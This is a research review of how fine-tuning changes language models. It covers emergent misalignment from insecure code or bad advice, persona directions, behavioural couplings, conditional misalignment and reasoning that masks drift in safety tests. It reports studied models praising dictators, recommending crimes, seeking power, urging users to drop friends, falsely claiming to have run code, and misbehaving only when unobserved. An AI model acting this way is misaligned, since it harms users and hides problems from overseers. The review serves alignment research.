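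Both gains disappeared when Sadasivan checked them. The coding test had cut off answers at 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the parent scored 36.0% and the adapted model 28.0%. Sadasivan blames the adapted model's long reasoning for the error, but the scores suggest that the short limit had mainly lowered the parent's score. The gain in recognizing uncertainty came from differences in how the judge scored the two models. Under identical conditions, the adapted model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the parent 12.39.

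The adapted model learned to use phrases such as "let me reconsider", but not to correct itself. When told that an answer was wrong, it fixed the answer 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the parent model.

Larger models did no better. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 83.5% to 67.7% on a later set of tests, and when asked for code it wrote essays about code. Sadasivan found that 89% of the teachers' answers in the model's training data were essays. Gemma 4 E2B, which has about 2.3 billion effective parameters, was trained on French cooking. Its answers included 45.2% of the required facts before training and 37.9% afterwards, although the training examples Sadasivan inspected contained the right facts.

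Sadasivan suggests that the models learned what the examples had in common. Almost every answer had the same warm opening and neat structure, while the facts varied.

### Teaching an assistant to ask questions

Malíčková (2026), in *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models*, tried to turn assistants into Socratic coaches that reply with short, probing questions. The training data consisted of 1,458 conversation pairs, with Slovak as the source language. A sweep of 405 training runs compared ranks, learning rates and other settings. Raising the rank from 4 to 16 lowered the average validation loss, a model's error in predicting held-out conversations, from 0.967 to 0.946. The sweep did not count the questions in the models' replies, so it provides little evidence about which settings best instill the persona.

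Smaller tests measured how often Llama 3.1 8B ended its replies with a question. The original model did so less than 1.5% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning with an adapter, the rate was 21.4%, and replies averaged 95 words. Malíčková then applied DPO with 440 preference pairs, which cut the average reply to about three words. DPO apparently did not make the model more likely to end with a question, since the rate averaged 21.6%, ranging from 12% to 32% across five kinds of conversation.

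The measure also missed some questions because it counted only replies that ended with a question mark. Before DPO, the model answered "I am very tired" with about 90 words that began "Tired or empty?", and the measure missed that question. After DPO, the model answered "From what?", which counted.

The rate was 12% in crisis conversations and 32% in joking or evasive ones, which Malíčková interprets as a sign that the model adapts to context. With about 25 prompts of each kind, the difference is only around five replies. And when a user said they felt like a burden to everyone, the model replied, "Who and what?" Malíčková acknowledges that such short questions could seem hostile to vulnerable people.

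In another test, with ten prompts per language, the model ended six Spanish replies, three English replies and no Slovak replies with a question. Malíčková blames how the model splits some languages into tokens and the lack of multilingual preference data. But a failure in the training language suggests that the model hadn't reliably learned to ask questions. Its replies averaged fewer than six words in all seven languages, so brevity carried over much better.

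### Size, data and scoring

Model size may explain part of Sadasivan's failure. The largest model in that study had about 2.3 billion effective parameters, while Maiya and colleagues succeeded with a 4-billion-parameter model. No one has tried the same training method across that range of sizes. Size probably isn't the whole explanation, because Malíčková's 8-billion-parameter model also learned a style more reliably than the intended behavior.

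The training data differed too. Sadasivan's examples shared a style that was easy to copy. Maiya and colleagues paired each answer in character with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, so the two answers differed mainly in persona. They also added thousands of texts that the model wrote itself. Lambert considers persona training easy and says the hard part is making data that matches what the developer intends.

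The scoring may matter most, because a classifier can recognize a loving or sarcastic persona from an answer's wording alone. Sadasivan's adapters also changed the wording of answers and might have passed such a test, but they failed because Sadasivan counted correct facts and repaired mistakes.

The traits also require different abilities. Most assistants can already act sarcastic or loving on request, and Gröger and colleagues found that eight examples were enough to bring out much of a trait like that. Checking one's work requires the ability to find mistakes, and a model that corrects only a tenth of its errors when told about them may have too little of that ability for an adapter to bring out.

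## Narrow training data and broad changes in character

Fine-tuning can also give a model a new character that nobody intended. In emergent misalignment, narrow harmful training leads to broad misbehavior. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on insecure code and it gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports misaligned answers at rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Models trained this way have praised dictators and recommended crimes.

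This differs from losing refusals because the model gives harmful answers to harmless questions. It therefore tests whether the parent model's good conduct survives outside the training topic.

### The two standard datasets

The insecure-code dataset has 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each answered with code that contains a security flaw, such as letting anyone edit a file. No answer mentions the flaw. A control dataset has the same requests, answered with secure code.

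Turner and colleagues later released a dataset of bad medical advice, which pairs 7,049 health questions with harmful answers. One answer to a heavy methamphetamine user is that withdrawal is mild and needs no professional help. This dataset also has a control set of good answers. Turner and colleagues released similar datasets of risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, but without controls.

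When Betley and colleagues also presented the insecure code as material for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared. This suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself. Nadaf did not find the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B. Models trained on the plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

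Most studies use the same scoring method. An AI judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially with the judge or the threshold. Mukherjee and colleagues scored 547,156 answers about medicine and home repair in two ways. With their own instructions, the judge labeled 25.4% of the answers unsafe, compared with 4.3% under the standard method.

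### Erosion or amplification

One explanation for emergent misalignment is erosion, in which fine-tuning weakens the effects of the parent's assistant training and the model drifts back to an earlier, less aligned state. The parent's good conduct would then be at least partly gone. Another is amplification, in which fine-tuning strengthens a persona direction for misbehaving characters that the parent already has. In that case, the good conduct may still be there but outweighed.

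Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tried to distinguish between the two explanations, mainly in Qwen2.5-32B. They fine-tuned its pretrained-only and assistant versions on insecure or secure code, using LoRA or full fine-tuning, and measured how each model's average activations shifted. They compared these shifts with two directions. The alignment direction runs from the pretrained-only model to the assistant, so erosion means moving backward along it. The persona direction runs from the average activations on aligned answers to the average on misaligned ones.

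All four fine-tuned assistants moved far back toward the pretrained-only model, with a similarity to the alignment direction of −0.75 to −0.80. This included the models trained on secure code, which behaved well, so this drift alone doesn't produce misalignment. All the training used plain text without chat markers, which may explain some of the drift. Only LoRA on insecure code moved the models toward the persona direction, with a similarity of 0.11 in the assistant and 0.15 in the pretrained-only model, compared with about 0 for LoRA on secure code.

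The scores are positive partly because Drake and Eberstadt computed the persona direction from the LoRA models that had become misaligned. The pretrained-only model is better evidence. After LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 1.8% of the time, even though it had no assistant training to lose.

Drake and Eberstadt then tested whether the direction causes misalignment. They took it from one fine-tuned model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. Over three training runs, the recipients gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% with a random direction of the same size. They left out a fourth run because its source model had given only one misaligned answer, too few to compute a direction. The effect is small, but it appeared on all eight test questions.

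The opposite test, ablation, required a model that misbehaved often, so the researchers used one fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Erasing its persona direction from one band of layers reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. Ablation therefore recovered much of the parent model's good conduct without retraining.

Nadaf found stronger effects in Qwen2.5-14B, using directions taken from the parent before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the parent on identical answers under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one, and extracted the main differences in its activations. Adding these directions to the unmodified parent raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to as much as 45.4%. After low-rank fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of answers were misaligned. Removing the directions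 throughout fine-tuning cut this to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%.

These results support amplification, but the removal also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was trained on, so it may have prevented the model from learning that advice rather than only from generalizing it. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated just 36% of the misalignment.

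Both explanations may be partly right. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models and found that harmful fine-tuning strengthens internal features linked to deception, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and weakens features linked to safety and the assistant's identity. When they searched a million web documents for the likely source of the harmful features, they found recurring stories about villains.

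### Is it really a persona?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that these models have not acquired a general evil persona. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, they used the parent model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the training data. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models given a system prompt telling them to be evil showed no consistent relationship between the two.

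Li and colleagues also found that persona directions don't always transfer between datasets. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, erasing the model's own persona direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but erasing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

Drake and Eberstadt also found different directions for different datasets, so this result challenges their work less than it may appear to. After correction for the general similarity of activations, the directions from their code and medical datasets had a similarity of 0.27, and the other pairs from their four datasets had similarities of 0.03 to 0.12. Directions from repeated training on the same code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to involve several related directions, each strongest on prompts that resemble its training data.

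Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose a third explanation, that the model loses its ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They had four large models answer a moral questionnaire while playing assigned characters. Training on insecure code reduced the models' consistency within a character by 65% on average, while training on secure code reduced it less. This loss could be an alternative to amplification, but the two could also occur together, since a model with one strongly amplified persona might play all the others badly.

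The parent model strongly affects the result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Activations from both pretrained-only and assistant models were predictive.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data

Drake and Eberstadt found that training on insecure code led to broad misalignment with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning. The table shows the share of all answers that were misaligned.

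| Training data and method | Pretrained-only parent | Assistant parent |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, LoRA | 1.84% | 3.41% |
| Insecure code, full | 0.06% | 0.34% |
| Bad medical advice, full | 21.25% | 22.12% |
| Good medical advice, full | 0.88% | 1.00% |

The insecure-code result held across four training runs. It is surprising because low-rank adapters usually preserve more of a model's general skills than full fine-tuning does. The result for bad medical advice shows that full fine-tuning does not always prevent emergent misalignment.

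Fine-tuning on insecure code caused more misalignment at lower ranks. In one series of runs, the misalignment rate was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Over the same range, the share of insecure code in the models' programs rose unevenly from 1.4% to 5.4%. At every rank tested, the adapter moved activations toward the persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away.

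The fully fine-tuned models often answered ordinary questions with code, which could hide misalignment. To check for this, Drake and Eberstadt prompted a version of Qwen specialized in coding to reason step by step, which raised the share of prose answers from about 26% to around 90%. At most 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned.

The learning rate for LoRA was also half the rate for full fine-tuning, whereas Thinking Machines Lab recommends a LoRA rate about ten times the full fine-tuning rate. The LoRA models had probably learned less of the coding task, so the limited rank may not be the only reason for the contrast. Drake and Eberstadt did vary the learning rate and length of full fine-tuning, and misalignment stayed at or below 1.6% of coherent prose answers.

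The contrast may also be specific to this model. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every LoRA rank. Gemma 2 27B learned to write more insecure code, but it gave misaligned answers only 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the control.

### Representational distance and capacity

Drake and Eberstadt explain the contrast by how far a training task is from general misbehavior and how much capacity the fine-tuning method has to learn that task. Security flaws in code are far from general misbehavior, and a low-rank adapter has little capacity to learn them separately, so it is easier to lower the training loss by strengthening an existing persona that also tends to write bad code. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the flaws directly. Bad medical advice is already close to general misbehavior, so training on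 it spreads the misbehavior even when the method has plenty of capacity.

To test this, they measured how the training loss changed when they shifted activations toward the persona direction. Before training, the slope was −0.52 for insecure code, so the shift reduced the loss, while a shift in a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning, the slope was close to zero, which may mean the model could now fit the data without the shift. But the starting slope for secure code was −0.37, which means much of the initial effect was not specific to insecure code.

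They also compared four datasets after full fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Rated explicitness of harm | Size of loss slope | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |

Training on the most openly harmful dataset did not have the broadest effect. Ranking the four datasets by slope gives the same order as ranking them by misalignment rate, although this would happen by chance one time in 24.

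Li and colleagues' experiments on format also fit the distance explanation. They rewrote bad advice as programming tasks and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. The test questions are in ordinary prose, so examples written as code are probably further from them.

However, Drake and Eberstadt's direct measure of distance barely separated medical advice from code, so the idea still lacks a good measurement. The theory also has trouble with GPT-4o, which does become misaligned after full fine-tuning on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may be closer to general misbehavior in that model, but they can't check this, and an explanation that allows the distance to differ for every model is hard to refute. Nor does the theory explain why low-rank adapters caused so little misalignment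 in the smaller Qwen models. They describe their work as a case study of one model family, and several of its results, including those in this table, come from a single training run.

They did not test LoRA on bad medical advice, where their theory predicts widespread misalignment. Nadaf found a misalignment rate of 27.7% after low-rank training on bad advice, which supports the prediction, though Nadaf used a smaller model and a different judge.

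### Predicting how far misbehavior spreads

Mukherjee and colleagues' formula for how a persona spreads to new topics also applies to unsafe advice. The relation is probit-linear, meaning that on the bell-curve scale, the rates of unsafe advice on the training topic and the new topic fall roughly on a straight line with slope β and intercept α. For this part of the study, the researchers trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad medical or extreme sports advice and tested them on other topics, such as cooking, cybersecurity and home repair.

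For Olmo 3 7B, trained on medical advice and tested on extreme sports, the published slope β is 0.82. Suppose one version of the model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 20% of sports questions (both figures are invented). If more training raises the medical rate to 84%, that rate moves from 0 to about 1 on the bell-curve scale. The sports rate then moves by 0.82, from −0.84 to −0.02, so the formula predicts that unsafe sports advice will rise from 20% to 49% without any further training on sports.

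The predictions are useful but rough. For models left out of the fit, the typical error was about ten percentage points.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, using LoRA at ranks from 1 to 256 and full fine-tuning. The slopes for LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13 on any of the five new topics. In the Olmo example, lowering the slope by 0.13 would reduce the predicted rate from 49% to 44%. A lower rank could still reduce the spread to new topics, but mainly by making the model learn less of the bad advice.

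### Do the two papers conflict?

Drake and Eberstadt found a large difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning when they trained on insecure code. Mukherjee and colleagues found almost none, but they did not test insecure code. Both papers found that full fine-tuning on bad medical advice spreads misbehavior. Drake and Eberstadt's theory predicts the similar slopes, because training on data close to general misbehavior should spread it whatever the method's capacity.

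The studies also differed in model size. The largest model in Mukherjee and colleagues' study had 14 billion parameters, and at that size Drake and Eberstadt found no clear effect of rank even with insecure code. The tests also differed in how closely they resembled the training data, since questions about cooking or home repair are much closer to medical advice than open-ended questions are to code.

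The papers disagree about what to expect in general. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the rank-64 adapter wrote the most insecure code but was the least misaligned elsewhere. Under the probit-linear relation, it should have been the most misaligned. This evidence is only suggestive, because there was one run per rank and the rates of insecure code were so low, but it casts doubt on whether the relation covers every kind of narrow training.

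A direct test would be to train the 32-billion-parameter model on both datasets, using LoRA and full fine-tuning on each, and then compare versions that learned the narrow task equally well. Adding Li and colleagues' rewritten datasets would show whether the gap between the two methods shrinks when the same insecure code appears as advice, as the distance explanation predicts.

### Limiting the spread

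Changing which layers were trained had a larger effect than changing the rank. Mukherjee and colleagues restricted training to three consecutive layers at a time. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers produced a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of training and test topics. In Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last three layers typically lowered the slope by 0.28 compared with training the whole model.

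A lower slope doesn't guarantee less misbehavior, because α can change too. The researchers also compared early-layer and late-layer models that gave unsafe answers at nearly the same rate on the training topic. When that rate was at least 50%, the late-layer models' unsafe rate on new topics was typically 28 percentage points lower than the early-layer models'. Across all comparisons, the typical difference was only about 2 points, partly because many models had learned little of the unsafe behavior.

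Late-layer training did not reduce the spread of sycophancy, which stayed nearly complete whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. They suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily. The format of the data may also contribute. In the training examples they show, users give their name and state a mistaken belief. If the test questions follow the same pattern, they differ from the training examples only in topic.

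Interfering with the persona direction during training can reduce misalignment or increase it. When Drake and Eberstadt erased the direction throughout low-rank training on insecure code, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they erased a random direction. But in a 7-billion-parameter model, pushing activations away from the direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 24% to 50%. They think training compensated for the push by strengthening the persona.

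Inoculation prompting worked better on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt presented the code during training as a requested security exercise, which reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 0.0%. However, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites research in which inoculation prompting only hid the misalignment from general tests, and the misalignment reappeared on prompts that resembled the training data.

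## Tendencies that ordinary tests do not show

A fine-tuned model can pass the standard tests for emergent misalignment and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. With a system prompt instruction to write each answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% after training on 20% insecure code and 25.0% after training on 90%.

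The cue doesn't have to involve code. Dubiński and colleagues trained another GPT-4o model on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

A tester who knows the training data can look for cues like these. But a tendency can also stay hidden until someone trains the model further or switches off its step-by-step reasoning.

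### Behavioral couplings

*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies tendencies that appear only after further training. In a behavioral coupling, fine-tuning a model to show one behavior also brings out another.

One of their examples is Ducky, a fictional character that explains science in the voice of a friendly rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends and rely on Ducky instead. The researchers had an AI model write 1,000 documents about Ducky, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels. They mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained all the weights of Qwen3.5-9B to predict the combined text.

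Next, they trained a rank-64 adapter on 1,000 science questions answered in the voice of a rubber duck. None of the examples involved friendship. Finally, they told the model about troubles with a friend and counted how often it encouraged the user to drop the friend in favor of the model.

Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and two more characters. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees, and Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum computing to conquer humanity. In each case, they trained the adapter only on the first of the character's two behaviors, and the table shows how often the second appeared.

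| Training | Rate of the second behavior |
|---|---|
| Documents only | 0% |
| Adapter only | 0% |
| Documents, then an adapter for the first behavior | 23–93% |
| Documents, then an adapter for a similar behavior | 0–10% |

The last row, which covers only the Qwen model, gives the results of a test of whether any further training would have had the same effect. The adapter taught the model to explain science like Mickey Mouse or like a schoolteacher instead of, for example, in a rubber duck's voice. The model then discouraged friendships in 4% and 0% of its answers, respectively.

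This contrast is less convincing for Acaciawl because the model may have learned it as a rule. The instructions for writing its documents included the claim that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. The instructions for Ducky contained nothing similar, so Ducky is the better evidence.

Ducky's habits were linked in only one direction. When trained with an adapter to discourage friendships, the model did so every time but never adopted the duck's voice. The training answers were in an ordinary style, which may have worked against that voice. For the other two characters, training the second behavior brought out the first in at least 97% of answers.

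These results make it harder to determine what an adapter preserves. The model never discouraged friendships before it had the adapter, so testing its behavior then would not have revealed a tendency to do so. The adapter's training data gave no reason to look for this tendency either.

### Chains, prompts and unlearning

Two behaviors can become coupled even if no document mentions both. Hahm and colleagues added 1,000 documents that paired discouraging friendships with recommending Johnnie Walker whisky as a birthday present for classmates. None of the documents linked whisky to rubber ducks. After training on the duck's voice alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its answers. The figures were 71% for Quanquer and 100% for Acaciawl. A developer who searched the training data for documents containing both behaviors would have missed the connection.

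A prompt can also bring out the second behavior. When Hahm and colleagues told the document-trained model that it was a cheerful rubber duck, it discouraged friendships in 45% of its answers, averaged over three wordings. The original Qwen model never did so with the same prompts. This fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that an adapter often brings out something the parent can already do. Prompting also gives testers an easier way to search for couplings, although they would still have to guess the right prompt.

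The researchers got a similar result by adding a direction for the duck's voice to the model's activations. They tried many combinations of layer and strength, testing each with only ten answers, and in the most effective one the model discouraged friendships in 70% of its answers. The maximum was still 60% after they removed the overlap between this direction and the one for discouraging friendships, which could have explained the effect.

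Hahm and colleagues prevented the second behavior by using unlearning before they trained the adapter. They lowered the probability of 1,000 example answers that discouraged friendships. The model then learned the duck's voice as well as it had without unlearning, and it never discouraged friendships. The method worked for all three characters, but it requires knowing in advance which behavior to remove. The researchers tested it only against the original adapter training, so other training or prompts might still bring the behavior back.

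### How closely planted characters resemble pretraining

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect couplings from ordinary pretraining. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that later training makes the assistant more like the kind of character who would give the training answers, so the assistant also takes on that character's other traits. On this account, emergent misalignment is an unplanned coupling between writing insecure code and being malicious.

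Hahm and colleagues' characters are an exaggerated version of this. Half of the added text was about a single character, and the model was trained on it shortly before the adapter was trained. In real pretraining, a character like Ducky would be one of a vast number, and much more training would follow.

Another reason for caution is that narrowly trained test models may be poor substitutes for ordinary ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models trained on narrow data, many of them on synthetic documents. Given the changes that training had made to the models' activations on unrelated text, an AI investigator identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. Broad chat training left little or no such trace. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text removed most of the traces.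 Hahm and colleagues used the same proportion, which partly answers this objection.

Documents can have lasting effects even when they make up a small share of pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with synthetic documents about AI systems as roughly 1% of the text. After identical assistant training, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 34% for a model trained without them. Documents about misbehaving AI had no lasting harmful effect. However, the 1% was still about 5 billion tokens, and the study measured open choices rather than couplings. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether couplings like Ducky's form in realistic pretraining data.

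### Measuring drift at known doses

In Kaplan's study, the hidden tendency came from the adapter itself. Kaplan trained rank-16 adapters for two assistant models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100% and keeping the other answers correct. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same. This "dose series" shows how much harmful data it takes to change a model. Comparing each adapter with the one trained only on correct advice separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general.

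The main test, on self-interest, measured whether a model declines chances to gain more resources, access or influence than its task requires. It had 30 questions, each in six wordings. Similar tests measured whether a model accepts human oversight and refuses harmful requests. Another AI model classified each answer as aligned or not.

Kaplan first measured how much the scores vary when the model stays the same. In this null test, every version of a model answered every question twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers had to be noise. The difference was typically about 3 percentage points. On self-interest, it was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance at the usual 5% level.

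Kaplan also calculated the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable drift ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

SE is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in a measured difference. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. The true change has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold for the estimate to pass it four times out of five. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. A more consistent judge would have helped less than adding questions, because the judge's inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise.

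Small reported rates of emergent misalignment look less certain given the sample sizes needed to compare them. Distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent answers from each model. The standard test has only eight questions, and repeated answers to the same question aren't independent.

### The same adapters with reasoning on and off

Of Kaplan's two models, Llama 3.1 8B answers directly, while Qwen3.5-9B has an optional reasoning mode in which it works through a question first. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the adapter trained on correct advice. The last column shows how far Qwen's activations moved along a persona direction for power-seeking, as a share of the movement at 100% harmful data.

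| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen, internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

When Qwen reasoned first, its answers looked unchanged until more than three quarters of the training data was harmful. The test could detect changes of about 3 points in that setting, so imprecise measurement doesn't explain this result. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily fewer aligned answers as the harmful share rose, although the drop at 25% was too small to distinguish from noise. Llama's answers showed the change directly.

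Medical advice followed the same pattern. The Qwen adapter trained on 75% harmful data gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off and 2% with reasoning on.

The internal readings moved roughly in step with Qwen's behavior when reasoning was off. They tracked Llama's behavior less closely. At 75% harmful data, Llama's internal reading had moved 94% of its full distance, but its behavior had made only 61% of its full change.

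Harmless training also shifted the readings. The adapter trained only on correct advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading, and replacing that advice with harmful advice added a shift only about half as large. Yet the correct-advice adapter made the model no less aligned on self-interest, so relying on the raw reading would have raised a false alarm. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026), whose code Kaplan used, describes a monitor trained to predict misalignment from such readings. The monitor agreed with a separate behavioral test about whether a model was safe in 96.4% of 468 cases.

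### Survival or concealment?

An unchanged score can mean that a disposition survived fine-tuning or that the test failed to detect a change. Kaplan favors the second explanation and treats the results with reasoning turned off as the true measure of what the adapter learned.

The parent's disposition may still have survived when the model reasons before answering. The training examples contained no reasoning, so Qwen with its reasoning off was in the condition most like its training. The adapter may have changed how the model answers directly while leaving much of its behavior after reasoning intact. The practical risk is the same under either interpretation, because companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, and a safety test with reasoning on is weak evidence of how the same model behaves with reasoning off.

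One worry is that the model reasons its way to a misaligned conclusion and then gives an innocent answer. Kaplan found little sign of this. At 75% harmful data, misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in 6 of 349 replies. The check was rough, because Kaplan had validated the classifier on answers and not on reasoning.

A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run with 75% harmful data, aligned answers fell by 21 points when the model did not reason first and by 5 points when it reasoned for up to 256 tokens, even though that limit usually cut it off before it finished reasoning.

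Kaplan then replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or of one repeated sentence. The drop was 23 points with nothing before the answer, 15 points with either filler, and 5 points with real reasoning. This suggests that the content of the reasoning matters. Filler may also help, but the evidence is weak because it made a statistically significant difference in only one of four comparisons.

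Kaplan offers three explanations, and more than one could be true. The adapter may mainly have changed direct answers, which would fit the view that the disposition survives. Reasoning may also bring back the effects of the developer's original safety training. Finally, reasoning makes every version of the model more aligned, which leaves less room for differences to show. With up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, even the adapter trained on correct advice rose from 84% to 97% aligned. This effect can't account for a gap of 30 points, however. Training an adapter on harmful answers that include reasoning would test the first explanation directly.

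The result may not apply to every reasoning model. Chua and colleagues (2025), whom Kaplan cites, found misaligned answers in a larger Qwen model with reasoning on, though they trained it on entirely harmful data. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that longer reasoning can even make alignment worse. Kaplan's method may also have exaggerated the protection, because Kaplan discarded and retried any attempt in which Qwen ran out of tokens before answering, and the longest reasoning seemed to come with the most misaligned answers.

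Guo and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can make models stop refusing harmful requests even though an internal refusal signal remains. Kaplan's study found the opposite mismatch, in which the internal state changed but the answers stayed the same.

### What an average can miss

A model's overall score can barely move while one disposition changes a lot. In a preliminary run on seven dispositions, Kaplan found that training only on harmful advice lowered Qwen's overall rate of aligned answers by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16.

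The largest of several noisy changes tend to be overestimates, so Kaplan wrote new questions for these two dispositions. The drop on self-interest shrank to 12 points but remained clear. The change in acceptance of oversight was no longer reliable with reasoning on.

Even fine-tuning on correct medical advice changed some dispositions and not others. Neither model became less aligned on self-interest, but Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 percentage points lower than its parent's, and Qwen's was 31 points lower with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and the refusal test had only 35 questions, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

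Changes can also go in opposite directions and partly cancel out. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuned versions of two open models became riskier on average in many categories but safer on copyright.

Comparing dispositions is harder when they start from different rates. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore divides each change by the room left for the behavior to get worse:

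Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of misaligned behavior before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 20% to 40% is a quarter of the largest possible increase, while a rise from 60% to 80% is half. The paper gives an average for ranking models but treats the results for each behavior as more important.

Averaging over questions also hides these tendencies. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the Python system prompt, its overall rate of misaligned answers was only 0.41%, but those answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions.

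### Finding a tendency by training it

How quickly a model learns a behaviour might reveal a hidden tendency toward it that prompts don't. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used adapters to make five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when told in the system prompt that nobody would review their answers. One version stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt could not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls.

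The researchers then trained all the models on examples that openly showed the bad behavior, but updated only a small, random share of the parameters. When they updated 5% of the parameters, each model with a hidden tendency learned the behavior faster than its control. Training too many parameters removed the difference because every model learned the behavior. Measuring how quickly a model relearns lost refusals relies on the same logic.

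The method also worked on a tendency that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. When trained on examples of this with 5% of an adapter's parameters, it scored 64% as high as it did with the whole adapter. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which no prompt had triggered in an extensive search.

Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method misses a tendency or falsely detects one, and the method doesn't show what triggers the behavior. It also requires examples of the behavior an auditor suspects, and an auditor of the Ducky model would have had little reason to write examples about friendship.

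## Tests of safeguards for open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train an adapter for it, and the developer cannot check the result or take the weights back. Filters that run alongside the model offer little protection because whoever runs the model can switch them off, so lasting protection has to be in the weights.

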